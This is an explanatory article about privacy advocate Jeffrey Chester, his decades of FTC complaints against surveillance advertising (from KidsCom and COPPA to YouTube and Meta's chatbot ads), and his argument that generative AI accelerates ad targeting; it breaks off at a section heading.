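# Jeffrey Chester on generative AI, commercial surveillance and advertising

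## Who is Jeffrey Chester, and what did he warn about before generative AI?

Jeffrey Chester is an American consumer and privacy advocate who runs the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), a nonprofit in Washington, DC. Since the 1990s he has campaigned against commercial surveillance, in which companies collect and analyze data about people for profit, chiefly through advertising. Much of his work consists of reading what advertisers tell one another in trade magazines, conference programs and award entries, and reporting it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

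In a September 2026 comment to the FTC, posted in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Newsroom*, Chester complained that the agency did not understand surveillance pricing (setting a person's price from data about that person) and pointed to companies' adoption of generative AI, which produces text, images and conversation. He argues that this technology strengthens a system of tracking and persuasion that he had already spent decades describing. Some of his earlier warnings about that system are old enough to check against what has happened since.

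Chester thinks the ad industry needs clear rules about consumer data but is not innately evil, according to Digiday's *Why Jeff Chester Thinks the Online Ad Industry Stinks at Privacy*. He also called the fight over that data "an arms race."

Chester came to media policy from social work. He earned a master's degree in social work at Berkeley in 1978 and worked as a psychiatric social worker, investigative journalist and documentary filmmaker, according to the reference entry *Chester, Jeff*. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Our Staff* page also lists him as a former Jungian-oriented psychotherapist. In the 1980s he helped lead the campaign that persuaded Congress to create the Independent Television Service for public television. In 1990 he co-founded a group defending artists' freedom of expression, and a year later he started a project on cable television reform for the consumer advocate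 Ralph Nader, according to *Center for Digital Democracy*, a web profile from about 2007.

Chester then founded the Center for Media Education with the media scholar Kathryn Montgomery in 1991 or 1992 (accounts differ). She was its president, and he was executive director until 2000. He set up CDD in 2001. CDD treats the older center as its predecessor and sometimes counts that center's achievements as its own, so when CDD describes its work in the 1990s, it may mean the older center's.

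### Children's data and the origin of COPPA

The Center for Media Education became known for *Web of Deception*, a March 1996 report on online advertising to children. Montgomery and Pasnik (1996) wrote it, and Chester appears only in the acknowledgments. The center had spent six months monitoring children's websites, reading the trade press and interviewing people in media and advertising.

Montgomery and Pasnik described how websites could collect data from children by asking them questions and by tracking their visits. The Batman Forever site invited children to help Commissioner Gordon with a "Gotham Census," which included questions about how likely they were to buy particular videos. Netscape's browser stored small files called cookies on the user's computer, which let a site recognize a returning visitor and look up earlier visits. A cookie is usually a label, and the company keeps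 the log, though Montgomery and Pasnik described the cookie itself as a log of every site visited. A marketer who combined the answers with the tracking data would have a profile and could tailor an ad to one particular child. They called this microtargeting and reported the industry's forecast, a good one for 1996, that it would become the main form of online marketing.

They wanted the FTC to investigate, and they proposed principles that would rule out collecting personal information from children, microtargeting, and direct interaction between children and product characters such as Tony the Tiger. Companies were indignant, and a Nabisco spokesman told the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Internet Marketing to Kids Is Seen as a Web of Deceit*, that the center was preying on people who knew little about the internet. The libertarian magazine Reason treated the report as scaremongering in *Cyber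 Seducers* (1996).

The test case was KidsCom, a site for children aged 4 to 15 owned by SpectraCom, a market research company. Children had to fill in a questionnaire to enter the site, and could earn points toward prizes by answering more surveys. SpectraCom's president said the company needed the information to match electronic pen pals and did not sell its list of 25,000 registered children. The center petitioned the FTC in May 1996. FTC staff replied to Montgomery and Chester in July 1997, in a letter headed *Petition Requesting Investigation of, and Enforcement Action Against SpectraCom, Inc* (1997).

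That letter is a good introduction to the law on which Chester has relied ever since. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices and unfair ones, and each has its own test:

- A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices.
- A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

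So a company can break the law without telling a lie if the injury is serious enough. The staff thought both tests applied to KidsCom. The site deceptively told children that surveys would earn them points without telling them or their parents about the market research. It also gave children's first names, ages and email addresses to other registered users as "key pals," and an adult posing as a child could have used this information to contact them. Releasing such data without notifying parents and giving them some control was likely to be unfair.

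The staff nevertheless recommended no enforcement against KidsCom. The site had changed its practices, and there was no evidence that it had given identifiable data to outside marketers. So many other sites were also collecting children's information that the staff thought general guidance on the law would be more useful.

The center's *Web of Deception* had presented KidsCom as a tracking operation and quoted SpectraCom's boast that its software could track all connections to its servers. But according to a footnote in the letter, the FTC staff found no cookies, no log of individual children's paths through the site and no microtargeting. At least by 1997, SpectraCom's website did less than the company claimed in its sales pitch. Relying on marketers' own material always carries this risk, which comes up again in Chester's later work.

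In 1998 Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires parental consent before online services collect personal data from children under 13. CDD says that the older center "led the campaign" for the law. On its page for the report *Web of Deception*, CDD makes the stronger claim that the report "triggered" the law.

An account from outside the group gives more of the credit to the government. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, Bedoya (2023), then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Congress acted in response to the FTC's own 1998 survey of 212 children's sites, which found that 89 percent collected personal information from children. Senator Richard Bryan, the bill's lead sponsor, was "startled" by the findings. The FTC had also held its first workshop on online consumer privacy in April 1995, almost a year before *Web of Deception* appeared.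 FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky later testified for the agency in support of the bill.

But Bedoya's history also includes the center. He identified the KidsCom letter as the agency's first advisory opinion touching on children's privacy, and he quoted Montgomery's Senate testimony, where she warned about psychological profiles of children built from tracking data. It seems fair to say that the center "led the campaign" among outside advocates, but saying it "triggered" the law goes too far, because the FTC's survey came between the report and the law. The law was also milder than what Montgomery and Pasnik had asked for, since it allows companies to collect children's data once a parent agrees.

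### *Digital Destiny*

Chester's book *Digital Destiny: New Media and the Future of Democracy* came out in January 2007, when the pressing question in his field was who would control broadband. He argued that earlier media such as television had arrived with promises of democratic communication and ended up under the control of large companies, and that the internet could go the same way. Media and cable companies were lobbying in Washington for rules that would let them control what users could do online. He was especially critical of the Federal Communications Commission under Michael Powell. Eggerton noted in *Jeff Chester Finds His Digital Destiny* that Chester blamed the media mergers of that period for boosterism about the Iraq war and thin coverage of dissent.

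The other half of Chester's argument, about advertising, has held up better. Interactive media can record what each person watches or downloads, and when. His example was TiVo, a video recorder that people bought partly to skip commercials. TiVo collected data on which commercials they did not skip and sold it to advertisers. In an essay for *The Nation* in October 2006, Chester had predicted that such tools would follow people through email, messaging, mobile phones and searches, surrounding them with "enticing content for the lifelong sell."

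Chester's remedies included more publicly funded news programs, trusts through which the television networks would pay for news, broadband networks run by local governments, and subsidized access for people on low incomes. Cameron McWhirter, a reporter at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, reviewed the book for Nieman Reports. He thought Chester had identified real problems, and he called the passages on tracking the book's most lucid, but he found the remedies weak. They came after 191 of the book's 208 pages, and McWhirter did not think Chester had worked them through. He asked whether a city that ran a network would filter what passed over it, and who would gather the data on how citizens used it.

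The question about data is the hardest one for Chester, because a book that warns about tracking should have an answer. The remedies that McWhirter discussed addressed concentrated ownership, and none would have limited what an advertiser could do with a person's data. Chester developed his proposals on data mainly in his reports and FTC filings.

### Behavioral targeting and the health complaint

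Those filings often concerned behavioral targeting, the practice of choosing which ads a person sees from a record of what that person has done online. He had first taken the subject to the FTC in 2006. Typically, an advertising company has its code on many websites. When someone opens one of those pages, the code stores an identifying label in the browser, usually a cookie. When the same browser opens another site with the same code, the company reads the label and adds the visit to its record. After a few weeks, the record might contain several articles about joint pain and a visit to an online pharmacy. The company can then put that browser in a group that a maker of arthritis drugs will pay to reach, and the drug ad appears on an unrelated page, such as a weather page. Contextual advertising puts the arthritis ad beside an arthritis article instead, which requires no stored profile.

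In November 2010 CDD and three other groups (U.S. PIRG, Consumer Watchdog and the World Privacy Forum) asked the FTC to look at what this meant for medicine. Their *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Public Disclosure, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2010) named Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, AOL, WebMD and other companies. The groups described "condition targeting," in which marketers followed people across websites, added information from offline databases and sent them messages about a particular illness. They described companies mining patients' conversations on social media, and marketers looking for people with upcoming doctor's appointments, who could then ask for a brand by name. They also said that drug marketers were using neuromarketing to influence patients' "subconscious perceptions." Neuromarketing uses measurements of the brain, body or emotions to design more effective marketing.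 In its own summary, *FTC Complaint on Digital Pharma & Health Marketing* (2010), CDD added that free newsletters and prescription discounts were used to collect patients' data.

The groups alleged two main harms. The first was that hidden marketing would push people toward drugs they did not need, at a cost to them and to taxpayers. The second was that employers or health insurers could get hold of the profiles, a worry Ed Mierzwinski of U.S. PIRG raised, as reported in IAPP's *Groups bring complaint to FTC on health sites* (2010). Someone who had looked up a neighbor's illness might then pay more for insurance.

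The groups relied heavily on the industry's own words, including conference agendas, pages addressed to advertisers and a market study by the website Everyday Health of what it called the "pediatric and teen depression market." These sources are good evidence of what marketers were selling and hoped to do, but much weaker evidence of harm. In the best independent study in the opening pages, published in a medical journal in 2005, actors visited doctors posing as patients with symptoms of depression or a milder disorder. Those who asked for the antidepressant Paxil by name were more likely to be prescribed it. That supports the worry about drug advertising in general, but the experiment did not involve online tracking. Mierzwinski presented his insurance example only as a risk.

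The complaint was 144 pages long, and none of the companies had formally responded by January 2011, according to IAPP's *Groups ask FTC to investigate pharmaceutical marketing practices* (2011). In 2022, Chester raised a similar concern about Amazon's purchases of medical companies. He told the Associated Press, in *Insider Q&A*, that Amazon was "at its core" a retailer that wanted to sell people drugs and medical care along with detergent.

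### Doritos, teenagers and neuromarketing

In October 2011 CDD, Consumer Action, Consumer Watchdog and the Praxis Project filed the *Complaint and Request for Investigation of PepsiCo’s and Frito-Lay’s Deceptive Practices* (2011), about how Frito-Lay, a PepsiCo company, marketed Doritos to teenagers. The complaint grew out of a report on digital food marketing that Montgomery and Chester released the same day.

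One campaign, Hotel 626, was an online horror game that opened only after dark. It prompted players to switch on their webcams, photographed them unexpectedly, and later showed them the picture in a serial killer's lair. The sequel, Asylum 626, requested access to players' Facebook and Twitter accounts. It made them choose which of two Facebook friends to sacrifice and sent out messages that looked as if the players had written them. The game stopped just before the ending, and players needed a marker printed on the back of a Doritos bag to see the rest.

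The groups argued that this was deceptive in three ways. It disguised advertising as entertainment so that teenagers would not view it with their usual skepticism. It promised to respect players' privacy while collecting data the game did not need and letting other PepsiCo companies use it. It also passed off the company's messages as recommendations from friends. When a company targets teenagers, the FTC asks whether an ordinary teenager would be misled, so the groups had to show that Frito-Lay was targeting them.

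The industry's own material was most useful here. Frito-Lay told ABC News in 2009 that Hotel 626 was for people aged 18 and older, that the site screened visitors by age, and that it used webcam pictures only with permission and for no other purpose. But its advertising agency, Goodby, Silverstein & Partners, described Hotel 626 in its award entries as an online experience "targeted to teens," which is hard to reconcile with Frito-Lay's account. The agency also credited the game with more than two million bags sold in three weeks. That figure deserves more caution, because the agency was competing for prizes and the figure does not show how many bags would have sold without the game.

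The groups' case on neuromarketing was weaker. In their report, Montgomery and Chester listed it among five techniques to which they considered teenagers especially susceptible, and described it as the use of neuroscience to trigger "subconscious, emotional arousal." The complaint supported the claim of susceptibility with research showing that the brain regions that support self-control mature later than those that drive appetite and pleasure-seeking, and that teenagers make worse decisions when emotionally aroused. But this research on adolescents does not show that using brain measurements to design ads makes them more persuasive to teenagers.

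In *Consumer Groups Target PepsiCo Over Digital Marketing to Teens*, the trade outlet Next TV interpreted the groups as making a general point about the industry. The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action against Frito-Lay afterward.

### Wearables

Montgomery, Chester and Kopp (2016), in *Health Wearable Devices in the Big Data Era*, studied fitness bands, smartwatches and clothing with sensors, which collect data from the body. (Katharina Kopp, CDD's deputy director, had worked on the COPPA campaign in the 1990s.) The three expected such devices to routinely capture heart rate, temperature and movement, and eventually brain activity, moods and emotions. Companies could combine these readings with records from doctors and drug companies, and sort people into categories. They feared this would lead to discrimination in jobs, insurance and lending, as well as manipulative marketing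 and data breaches, with the sickest and poorest people likely to suffer most. In American University's *New report finds health wearable devices pose new consumer and privacy risks* (2016), Chester urged policy makers to "act decisively."

The research was broader than it had been for the complaints. The authors interviewed industry, privacy, health and technology experts and read the scholarly and legal literature and the trade press. They were also more willing to acknowledge the benefits, such as helping patients take their medicines on time. Even so, most of the harms in their summary are predictions of what "could" or "will likely" happen.

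This was a policy report, so the FTC had no case to decide. The report called for the law to treat all data from a health wearable as sensitive, so that companies would need a person's active consent before collecting or using it. It also opposed sharing the data with third parties for marketing. It argued that consent was not enough, because few people can follow what happens to their data, and suggested that the United States might need a new regulator to oversee it. The report listed "virtual personal '(ad)sistants'" among the coming techniques. Its opening example was an Under Armour fitness app that used IBM's Watson AI system and promised users a personal health consultant, trainer and assistant.

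## What have his complaints to the Federal Trade Commission achieved?

Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, and the agency does not have to act on it or explain why it did nothing. Its investigations are usually confidential, so it is often hard to tell whether a complaint started one. In *CDD Tells FTC It's Time to Regulate Commercial Surveillance Marketing*, a January 2022 comment to the agency, Chester reviewed nearly 25 years of filings and called the FTC an "enabler" of surveillance advertising. That assessment is too gloomy about the YouTube case, which ended in a large fine, and perhaps also about his 2006 complaint, for which he has elsewhere claimed a good deal of credit.

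### Behavioral targeting, 2006

CDD and U.S. PIRG filed a 50-page complaint about online advertising on November 1, 2006, according to a press release that beSpacific (2006) reproduced. Chester and Mierzwinski covered user tracking, behavioral targeting, audience segmentation, data mining, and the industry's growing concentration. They wanted an immediate formal investigation under Section 5 and an antitrust analysis.

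In MediaPost's interview *Democratizing BT*, Chester said he had hoped for a ruling that behavioral targeting was unfair and deceptive, and therefore prohibited, unless companies fully disclosed it and obtained users' consent. A company would have had to tell people in advance that it was putting a cookie on their computer, giving them a unique number and tracking what they did. He also said that the FTC had opened its investigation "as a result of our complaint." Chester (2026) made a similar claim in *CDD Tells Trump FTC to Regulate Commercial Surveillance Pricing*, describing CDD as "largely responsible" for the agency's inquiry into behavioral targeting.

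The FTC's own account partly supports him. Its *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Behavioral Advertising* (2008), given as testimony to a Senate committee, cited the complaint twice, once as an example of consumer groups asking the agency to act and once among the concerns its staff had set out to examine. But the testimony gave other reasons too. The FTC had held a workshop on the same practice in 1999. Several participants also raised tracking at its November 2006 hearings on the next decade of consumer protection, which the agency must have planned before the complaint arrived that month. The testimony also cited letters from another advocacy group and New York State's consumer protection board, and noted that Google's plan to buy the advertising company DoubleClick had amplified the concerns. Chester himself, in the 2022 comment, partly credited the campaign against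 that purchase for the FTC's workshops. The complaint was therefore one of several causes of the inquiry, and "largely responsible" is an overstatement.

The inquiry led to a two-day public meeting in November 2007, where Chester told the agency that "the time for fact-finding is over." The next month FTC staff proposed four principles for companies to follow voluntarily:

- Tell people about the tracking and let them choose whether to allow it.
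- Keep the data secure, and only for as long as necessary.
- Get people's express consent before using their data in a way that materially departs from earlier promises.
- Get express consent before using sensitive data, such as data about health, finances or children, for behavioral advertising.

The last principle was close to what Chester wanted, but it covered only sensitive data and was voluntary. The FTC told the Senate it was "cautiously optimistic" about self-regulation, although participants at its meeting had complained that the main industry scheme had few members, little enforcement and an opt-out that was hard to find. The agency preferred self-regulation to binding rules because it was flexible enough to keep up with changing business models. It also saw benefits in targeted ads, which could help pay for free services and appealed to some people. In one survey it cited, 55 percent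 of respondents thought an ad matched to their interests improved their time online to some degree. In two others, a majority were uncomfortable with the practice.

### Google and DoubleClick, 2007

In April 2007, Google agreed to pay $3.1 billion for DoubleClick, which placed targeted banner ads on popular websites. Within days, CDD, U.S. PIRG and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the FTC to stop the purchase unless Google accepted conditions. They argued that Google would know more about what people did on the internet than any other company, because it could combine DoubleClick's browsing records with its own search records. Under the conditions, reported in *Google-DoubleClick Raise Red Privacy Flags* (Mark, 2007), DoubleClick would have to strip cookies and other lasting identifiers from its records before handing them over. Google would have to publish a plan for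 meeting privacy standards, adopt a policy for destroying data, and give people reasonable access to what it held about them.

Google's deputy general counsel, Nicole Wong, replied that the complaint was "unsupported by the facts and the law" and identified no practice that fell short of accepted privacy standards. DoubleClick added that the data belonged to its clients, so Google would have no right to match it with searches. Wong's second objection was a real problem for the complaint, which was mostly about what Google would be able to do after the purchase. A Section 5 case normally needs a practice that a company has adopted or is about to adopt.

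The FTC demanded more information from Google and DoubleClick about their deal, a step that had usually led to a challenge or some change to the deal, according to EPIC's *Privacy?*. But in December 2007 the commissioners cleared the purchase by 4 votes to 1, without conditions. According to *FTC Clears Google-DoubleClick Merger* (Mark, 2007), the FTC found the purchase unlikely to reduce competition substantially because the two companies did not compete directly in any relevant market. It also believed that it had no legal authority to attach privacy conditions in a merger review, and that regulating one company's privacy practices could itself harm competition. Chester answered that privacy "is most certainly an antitrust issue," because Google's dominance rested on combining profiles from many sources.

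The groups lost the case, but Google later did what EPIC had warned about in 2007. In 2016 it changed its privacy policy so that it could link people's activity on other sites to their personal information for advertising.

### Ad auctions, 2010

Chester's next big target was a new way of selling ads. When someone opens a web page, an exchange offers the ad space to many advertisers at once, along with data about that person. The advertisers' software bids, and the winner's ad appears on the page. A marketer whom the groups quoted said the whole sale takes about 50 milliseconds.

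In April 2010 CDD, U.S. PIRG and the World Privacy Forum filed a 32-page complaint about these auctions that named Google, Yahoo, AppNexus, Rubicon Project and others. In their press release, *CDD, U.S. PIRG, and World Privacy Forum Call on Federal Trade Commission* (Center for Digital Democracy, 2010), the groups objected above all to companies instantly combining people's browsing with offline databases. They wanted the FTC to require an opt-in and to make companies admit that the data was personally identifiable. They also wanted a report to Congress within six months and action on "redlining," in which a site might withhold articles from people whom advertisers did not value.

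Their remaining request was fair payment for consumers' data. This fits awkwardly with their other requests, because paying people for their profiles would give the poorest the most reason to accept tracking.

The FTC does not seem to have taken any public action on the complaint. In 2022 Chester said the agency had had "countless opportunities to challenge" practices including the real-time trading of profiles.

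### YouTube, 2018

The YouTube complaint was much more successful. It relied on a specific law, COPPA, rather than the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In April 2018 CDD and the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (now called Fairplay) led a coalition of more than 20 groups in accusing YouTube of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. A law clinic at Georgetown University represented the two lead groups.

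COPPA applies if a service is directed at children, or if its operator actually knows that it is collecting data from them. Under Google's terms, YouTube was for people aged 13 and over, and the company offered a separate app, YouTube Kids, for younger children. The coalition argued that the main site was full of nursery rhymes, cartoons and toy videos, some on channels with billions of views, and that Google sold advertisers access to this audience. It asked the FTC to investigate, stop the data collection and seek penalties.

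In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million, with $136 million going to the FTC and $34 million to New York State, whose attorney general had joined the case. It was by far the largest COPPA penalty until then. Much of the evidence that YouTube knew about its young viewers came from its own sales pitches. YouTube had told one toy company, Mattel, that it beat the top television channels at reaching children aged 6 to 11, and another, Hasbro, that it was the leading website among children. Yet it had told an advertising company that it had no users under 13 and so did not need to comply with COPPA.

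Chester has collected this kind of evidence for decades. It was unusually strong here because the FTC needed to prove that YouTube knew children were watching, not that its ads worked on them, and YouTube could hardly deny knowing about an audience it had advertised.

The settlement required YouTube to create a system for channel owners to label videos made for children, to warn those owners that COPPA might apply to them, and to train its staff. YouTube also said it would treat anyone watching a video made for children as a child, and would stop showing personalized ads on those videos, though contextual advertising could continue. These changes took effect in January 2020.

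Chester and his allies welcomed the reduction in targeting but thought the fine was far too small to deter Google. They had also wanted YouTube to move children's videos off the main site, but the videos stayed, and the settlement relied on channel owners to label them. Two of the five commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Rohit Chopra, voted against the settlement because they also thought it was too weak.

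The worry about labels had some basis. According to AdExchanger's *FTC Commissioner Mark Meador*, the FTC announced a $10 million settlement with Disney in September 2025 over allegations that the company failed to mark some of its YouTube videos as "made for kids" and improperly collected children's data as a result.

The coalition deserves a good part of the credit for the 2019 settlement. Within a year and a half of its complaint, the FTC brought a case against the company the coalition had named, under the law it had cited and on much the same theory. The coalition could not have won the settlement alone, since only the government could demand YouTube's internal documents and impose a fine.

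### The commercial surveillance rulemaking

Unlike a settlement, which binds one company, an FTC rule would bind the whole industry. Chester blames the shortage of rules partly on the agency's failed attempt, around 1980, to restrict advertising to children. Advertisers complained to Congress, and the FTC lost much of its power to make rules.

In January 2022 CDD backed a petition from the advocacy group Accountable Tech for a rule against surveillance advertising. CDD filed Chester's history of FTC inaction and, with four other groups, a comment titled *Call For an End to Manipulation, Exploitation, and Discrimination of Children* (Center for Digital Democracy, 2022), about the effects on children and teenagers. That August the FTC opened a rulemaking with its *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), an advance notice that asked the public whether rules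 were needed but proposed none. Responding in a joint comment posted by the Consumer Federation of America (2022), CDD, Fairplay and their allies asked for a ban on surveillance advertising to minors and limits on other commercial surveillance of them.

CDD and Fairplay also led 21 groups in a petition that November about design features that keep minors online, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and carefully timed ads. In their press release, *Advocates to FTC* (2022), the two groups argued that platforms use these features because more time online means more advertising revenue, and that the harms to children include lost sleep, poorer physical and mental health, and contact with predators. They wanted a rule defining when such features become unlawfully unfair. The Georgetown clinic drafted the petition, and Kopp spoke for CDD on it. The FTC published it in December as *Petition for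 Rulemaking of the Center for Digital Democracy, Fairplay, et al* (2022), but no rule has followed.

The commercial surveillance rulemaking drew more than 11,000 comments and then stalled. It was still listed as a "potential" rule in the FTC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025), published that September, but by August 2026 it had disappeared from the corresponding list in the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, wrote in May that the FTC "appears to have quietly abandoned" it. The agency does not seem to have formally withdrawn the rulemaking, but it has in effect dropped it.

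Chester can claim only a small share of the credit for starting it. The legal scholar María Angel, in *From Privacy to the Data Economy*, acknowledged that outside groups had asked for such rules, but traced the change of approach mainly to Commissioner Slaughter, beginning in 2019, and then to Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under President Biden. The term "commercial surveillance" was already familiar to Chester, who had described online advertising to *The New York Times* as a "commercial surveillance system" in 2007.

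### Meta's chatbots, 2025

On October 1, 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's spoken and typed conversations with its AI chatbots to personalize ads and other content on its apps, with no opt-out. On October 30, CDD, EPIC and 34 other groups objected in a letter to the FTC. The letter, Center for Digital Democracy's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), lists Chester as one of its two contacts. It illustrates his legal method, which is to start with promises a company has already made to the government and then add broader Section 5 arguments.

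Meta is under a 2020 consent order that grew out of an earlier case against Facebook, which CDD and EPIC had helped to bring. The groups pointed to several of the order's requirements. Meta must assess the privacy risks of any new or modified practice that uses consumer data before introducing it, and document the safeguards it adopts. It must keep records, undergo an independent assessment every two years and prepare a quarterly privacy report, which the FTC can demand to see. The order also prohibits Meta from misrepresenting how far it keeps people's information private.

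The groups argued that using chatbot conversations for ads was plainly a new practice, and riskier than tracking clicks, because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and politics. That seems right, but it does not show that Meta broke the order, since the company may have carried out the assessment. None of the duties the groups listed requires Meta to get the FTC's approval first.

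They argued that Meta's conduct was deceptive because people expect conversations with a digital assistant to stay out of advertising unless the company clearly says otherwise. Meta launched its chatbots in September 2023 and later disclosed that it used conversations to train AI, but the groups found no mention of advertising until October 2025. They considered a corporate blog post and a brief email about the privacy policy too little notice. But the email did tell users that Meta would use their interactions with AI to personalize ads, so the argument is stronger for conversations that people had before the announcement, if Meta uses those too.

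To prove unfairness, the groups had to show a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. They listed loss of privacy, reluctance to speak freely, algorithmic discrimination, and reputational and psychological harm. They also said that feeds built to hold attention could expose minors to harmful content. They cited good evidence that people confide in chatbots, including research on real conversations and a survey of teenagers. But they had no measurements of injury from ads based on those conversations, which would have been hard to get before the practice began. Meta could also reply that people can avoid the practice by not using its chatbots.

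The groups made five requests of the FTC:

1. Say publicly whether it had reviewed Meta's risk assessments, decide whether Meta had misrepresented the practice, and publish the findings.
2. Open a formal Section 5 investigation.
3. Make Meta suspend the plan until the FTC had finished investigating and approved it.
4. Finish work on a 2023 proposal to tighten the consent order, which would stop Meta from making money from minors' data.
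5. Issue guidance treating conversations with AI as sensitive data, with an opt-in for adults and a complete ban on commercial use for minors.

The request about the risk assessments was the most modest and probably the best, because outsiders cannot check the assessments. MediaPost's *FTC Seeks To Prohibit Facebook From Harnessing Minors' Data* reported that the agency had voted 3–0 to begin the process for the 2023 proposal, but that Bedoya, one of the three, doubted that the ban on making money from minors' data was closely enough connected to Meta's alleged violations. The Commission later decided, in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, that it had the power to reopen the order, but it had put the proceedings on hold by the time of the letter.

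Meta went ahead in December 2025. It says it does not personalize ads in this way for users it knows to be under 18, according to an August 2026 press release from Chester's organization.

The FTC does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. In September 2025, before the letter, it had begun a study of chatbots and children that included Meta, but this was not an enforcement action, according to eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure*. In January 2026 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's plans for new rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

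One more promising development came in September 2026, when the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible harm to consumers. But the news reports summarized in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) did not name all the companies or describe the conduct at issue, so it is unclear whether the investigation covers Meta or advertising.

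### The FTC after the 2025 firings

The FTC had also changed between fining YouTube and receiving the letter. By law it has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democrats, Slaughter and Bedoya, writing that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities," according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Slaughter's firing was lawful, overturning a 91-year-old precedent, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

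This makes it harder for Chester to get results from the FTC. A commissioner who pursues a company the president favors now risks being fired. An executive order from February 2025 also requires the FTC to send significant new rules to the White House for review. And Chester has lost the commissioners most likely to take up his arguments in public. Dissenters put their objections to the DoubleClick decision and the YouTube settlement on the official record, though they did not change either outcome. In April 2026 the agency approved its five-year plan by a vote of 2–0, according to PPC Land's *FTC's 2026-2030 plan puts Big Tech, kids' data and ad fraud*.

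But the firings cannot explain the earlier failures, because the FTC had members from both parties when it cleared Google's purchase of DoubleClick and left the ad auctions alone. Its current leaders also share some of Chester's concerns. *One year in, Trump FTC focused on kids privacy, light-touch AI rules* (Swift, 2026) describes a tight focus on children and much less interest in the privacy problems of advertising technology. On that evidence, a complaint about children brought under COPPA, like the YouTube one, still has a chance, but a broad complaint about how AI companies advertise to adults probably has very little.

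## What does he say generative AI changes in advertising, and does the evidence support him?

Chester's main claim about generative AI is that it is "accelerating the capabilities of the commercial surveillance model," which in his view the United States never properly regulated. The claim comes near the end of *Trump's TikTok Deal Would Further Entrench Big Tech Surveillance* (Chester, 2025), an article about the sale of TikTok's American business. He recalled that in the 1990s his group was one of the very few to oppose data tracking for targeted marketing. Industry lobbyists won, and he believes that is why the country still has no federal consumer privacy law. He thinks the present moment matters as much as the 1990s did.

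Chester worries about what companies do with AI and says nothing about AI acting on its own. He says they use it to gather and analyze more information about people, and then to "sell, influence and direct our behaviors." He also expects partnerships between AI and advertising companies to keep today's giants, and a few newcomers, in control.

The article asserts this acceleration without measuring it. His colleague Kopp (2026) gives a much more detailed account in *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report on children and teenagers dated June and released by CDD in August. Chester advised on strategy and supplied references, but Kopp says the arguments and conclusions are hers.

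### From a question to a sale

Kopp divides AI advertising into six steps that run as a loop. Suppose a 15-year-old opens a store's shopping assistant without logging in. She types that her skin is breaking out, there is a school dance on Friday and she has $20. Each step in this hypothetical example uses a technique Kopp describes.

1. Data collection: The system takes in her message and other signals, such as the time and the device she is using. She has volunteered her worry, her deadline and her budget, which an older system would have had to guess from her clicks.
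2. Profiling: A model trained on millions of other people's visits compares her session with theirs. It puts her in a group, perhaps young shoppers who are anxious about their skin and likely to buy today.
3. Targeting: A skincare brand has told the ad system only that it wants sales. The system predicts that her group will buy the brand's acne gel and selects it for her. Nobody at the brand decided to target a teenager.
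4. Ad creation: Generative AI writes a pitch for the gel in casual language that suits the group, and may make a picture to go with it.
5. Conversation: The pitch arrives as part of the assistant's reply. When she says the gel costs too much, the assistant suggests the travel size and mentions good reviews.
6. Measurement: She buys it. The system records that the smaller size closed the sale, and the company uses the result to adjust the earlier steps for the next shopper who resembles her.

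In the second and third steps, the system uses cohort-level inference, which predicts a person's response from the behavior of similar people. Older behavioral targeting would have needed a record of her past browsing, but this system needs only what she has just typed and what it has learned from other people. If she closes the window before paying, the company may hold no lasting record of her. Kopp argues that a legal right to see, correct or delete one's data is of little use in that case.

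This is a real gap, but it is unclear how much advertising falls into it. Kopp acknowledges that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company keeps its inferences, and that California law already covers inferences that a company can reasonably link to a person or household. The girl in the example also stops being anonymous at the checkout. The largest companies still rely heavily on people who have logged in. Amazon says it can connect advertisers to more than 90 percent of US households by linking their shopping, streaming and other activity.

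The best evidence on targeting comes from independent audits that Kopp cites. *Discrimination Through Optimization* (Ali et al., 2019) found that Facebook's own optimization skewed the delivery of job and housing ads by gender and race. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) found that Meta showed ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users, even when the targeting was neutral. Kopp reasons that the same mechanism can concentrate ads for fast food or cosmetic procedures on teenagers. That is plausible, but these audits did not test delivery by age. They also studied systems that choose who sees an ad, and companies used such systems long before generative AI.

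Generative AI mainly changes the fourth and fifth steps. Mondelez, which makes Oreos, expects it to cut the cost of producing marketing content by 30 to 50 percent. The company has already made an eight-second Milka chocolate video with a background that changes according to the viewer. L'Oréal reported producing up to 50,000 images and more than 500 videos a month with its system. These are company figures, but they support Chester's word "accelerating" fairly well, at least for the volume and variety of ads.

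They do not show that the ads work better. Amazon reports a 10.3 percent higher return on spending for one type of campaign when advertisers use AI-generated images, but advertisers who adopt its newest tools may also be better at advertising.

### The survey of nine companies

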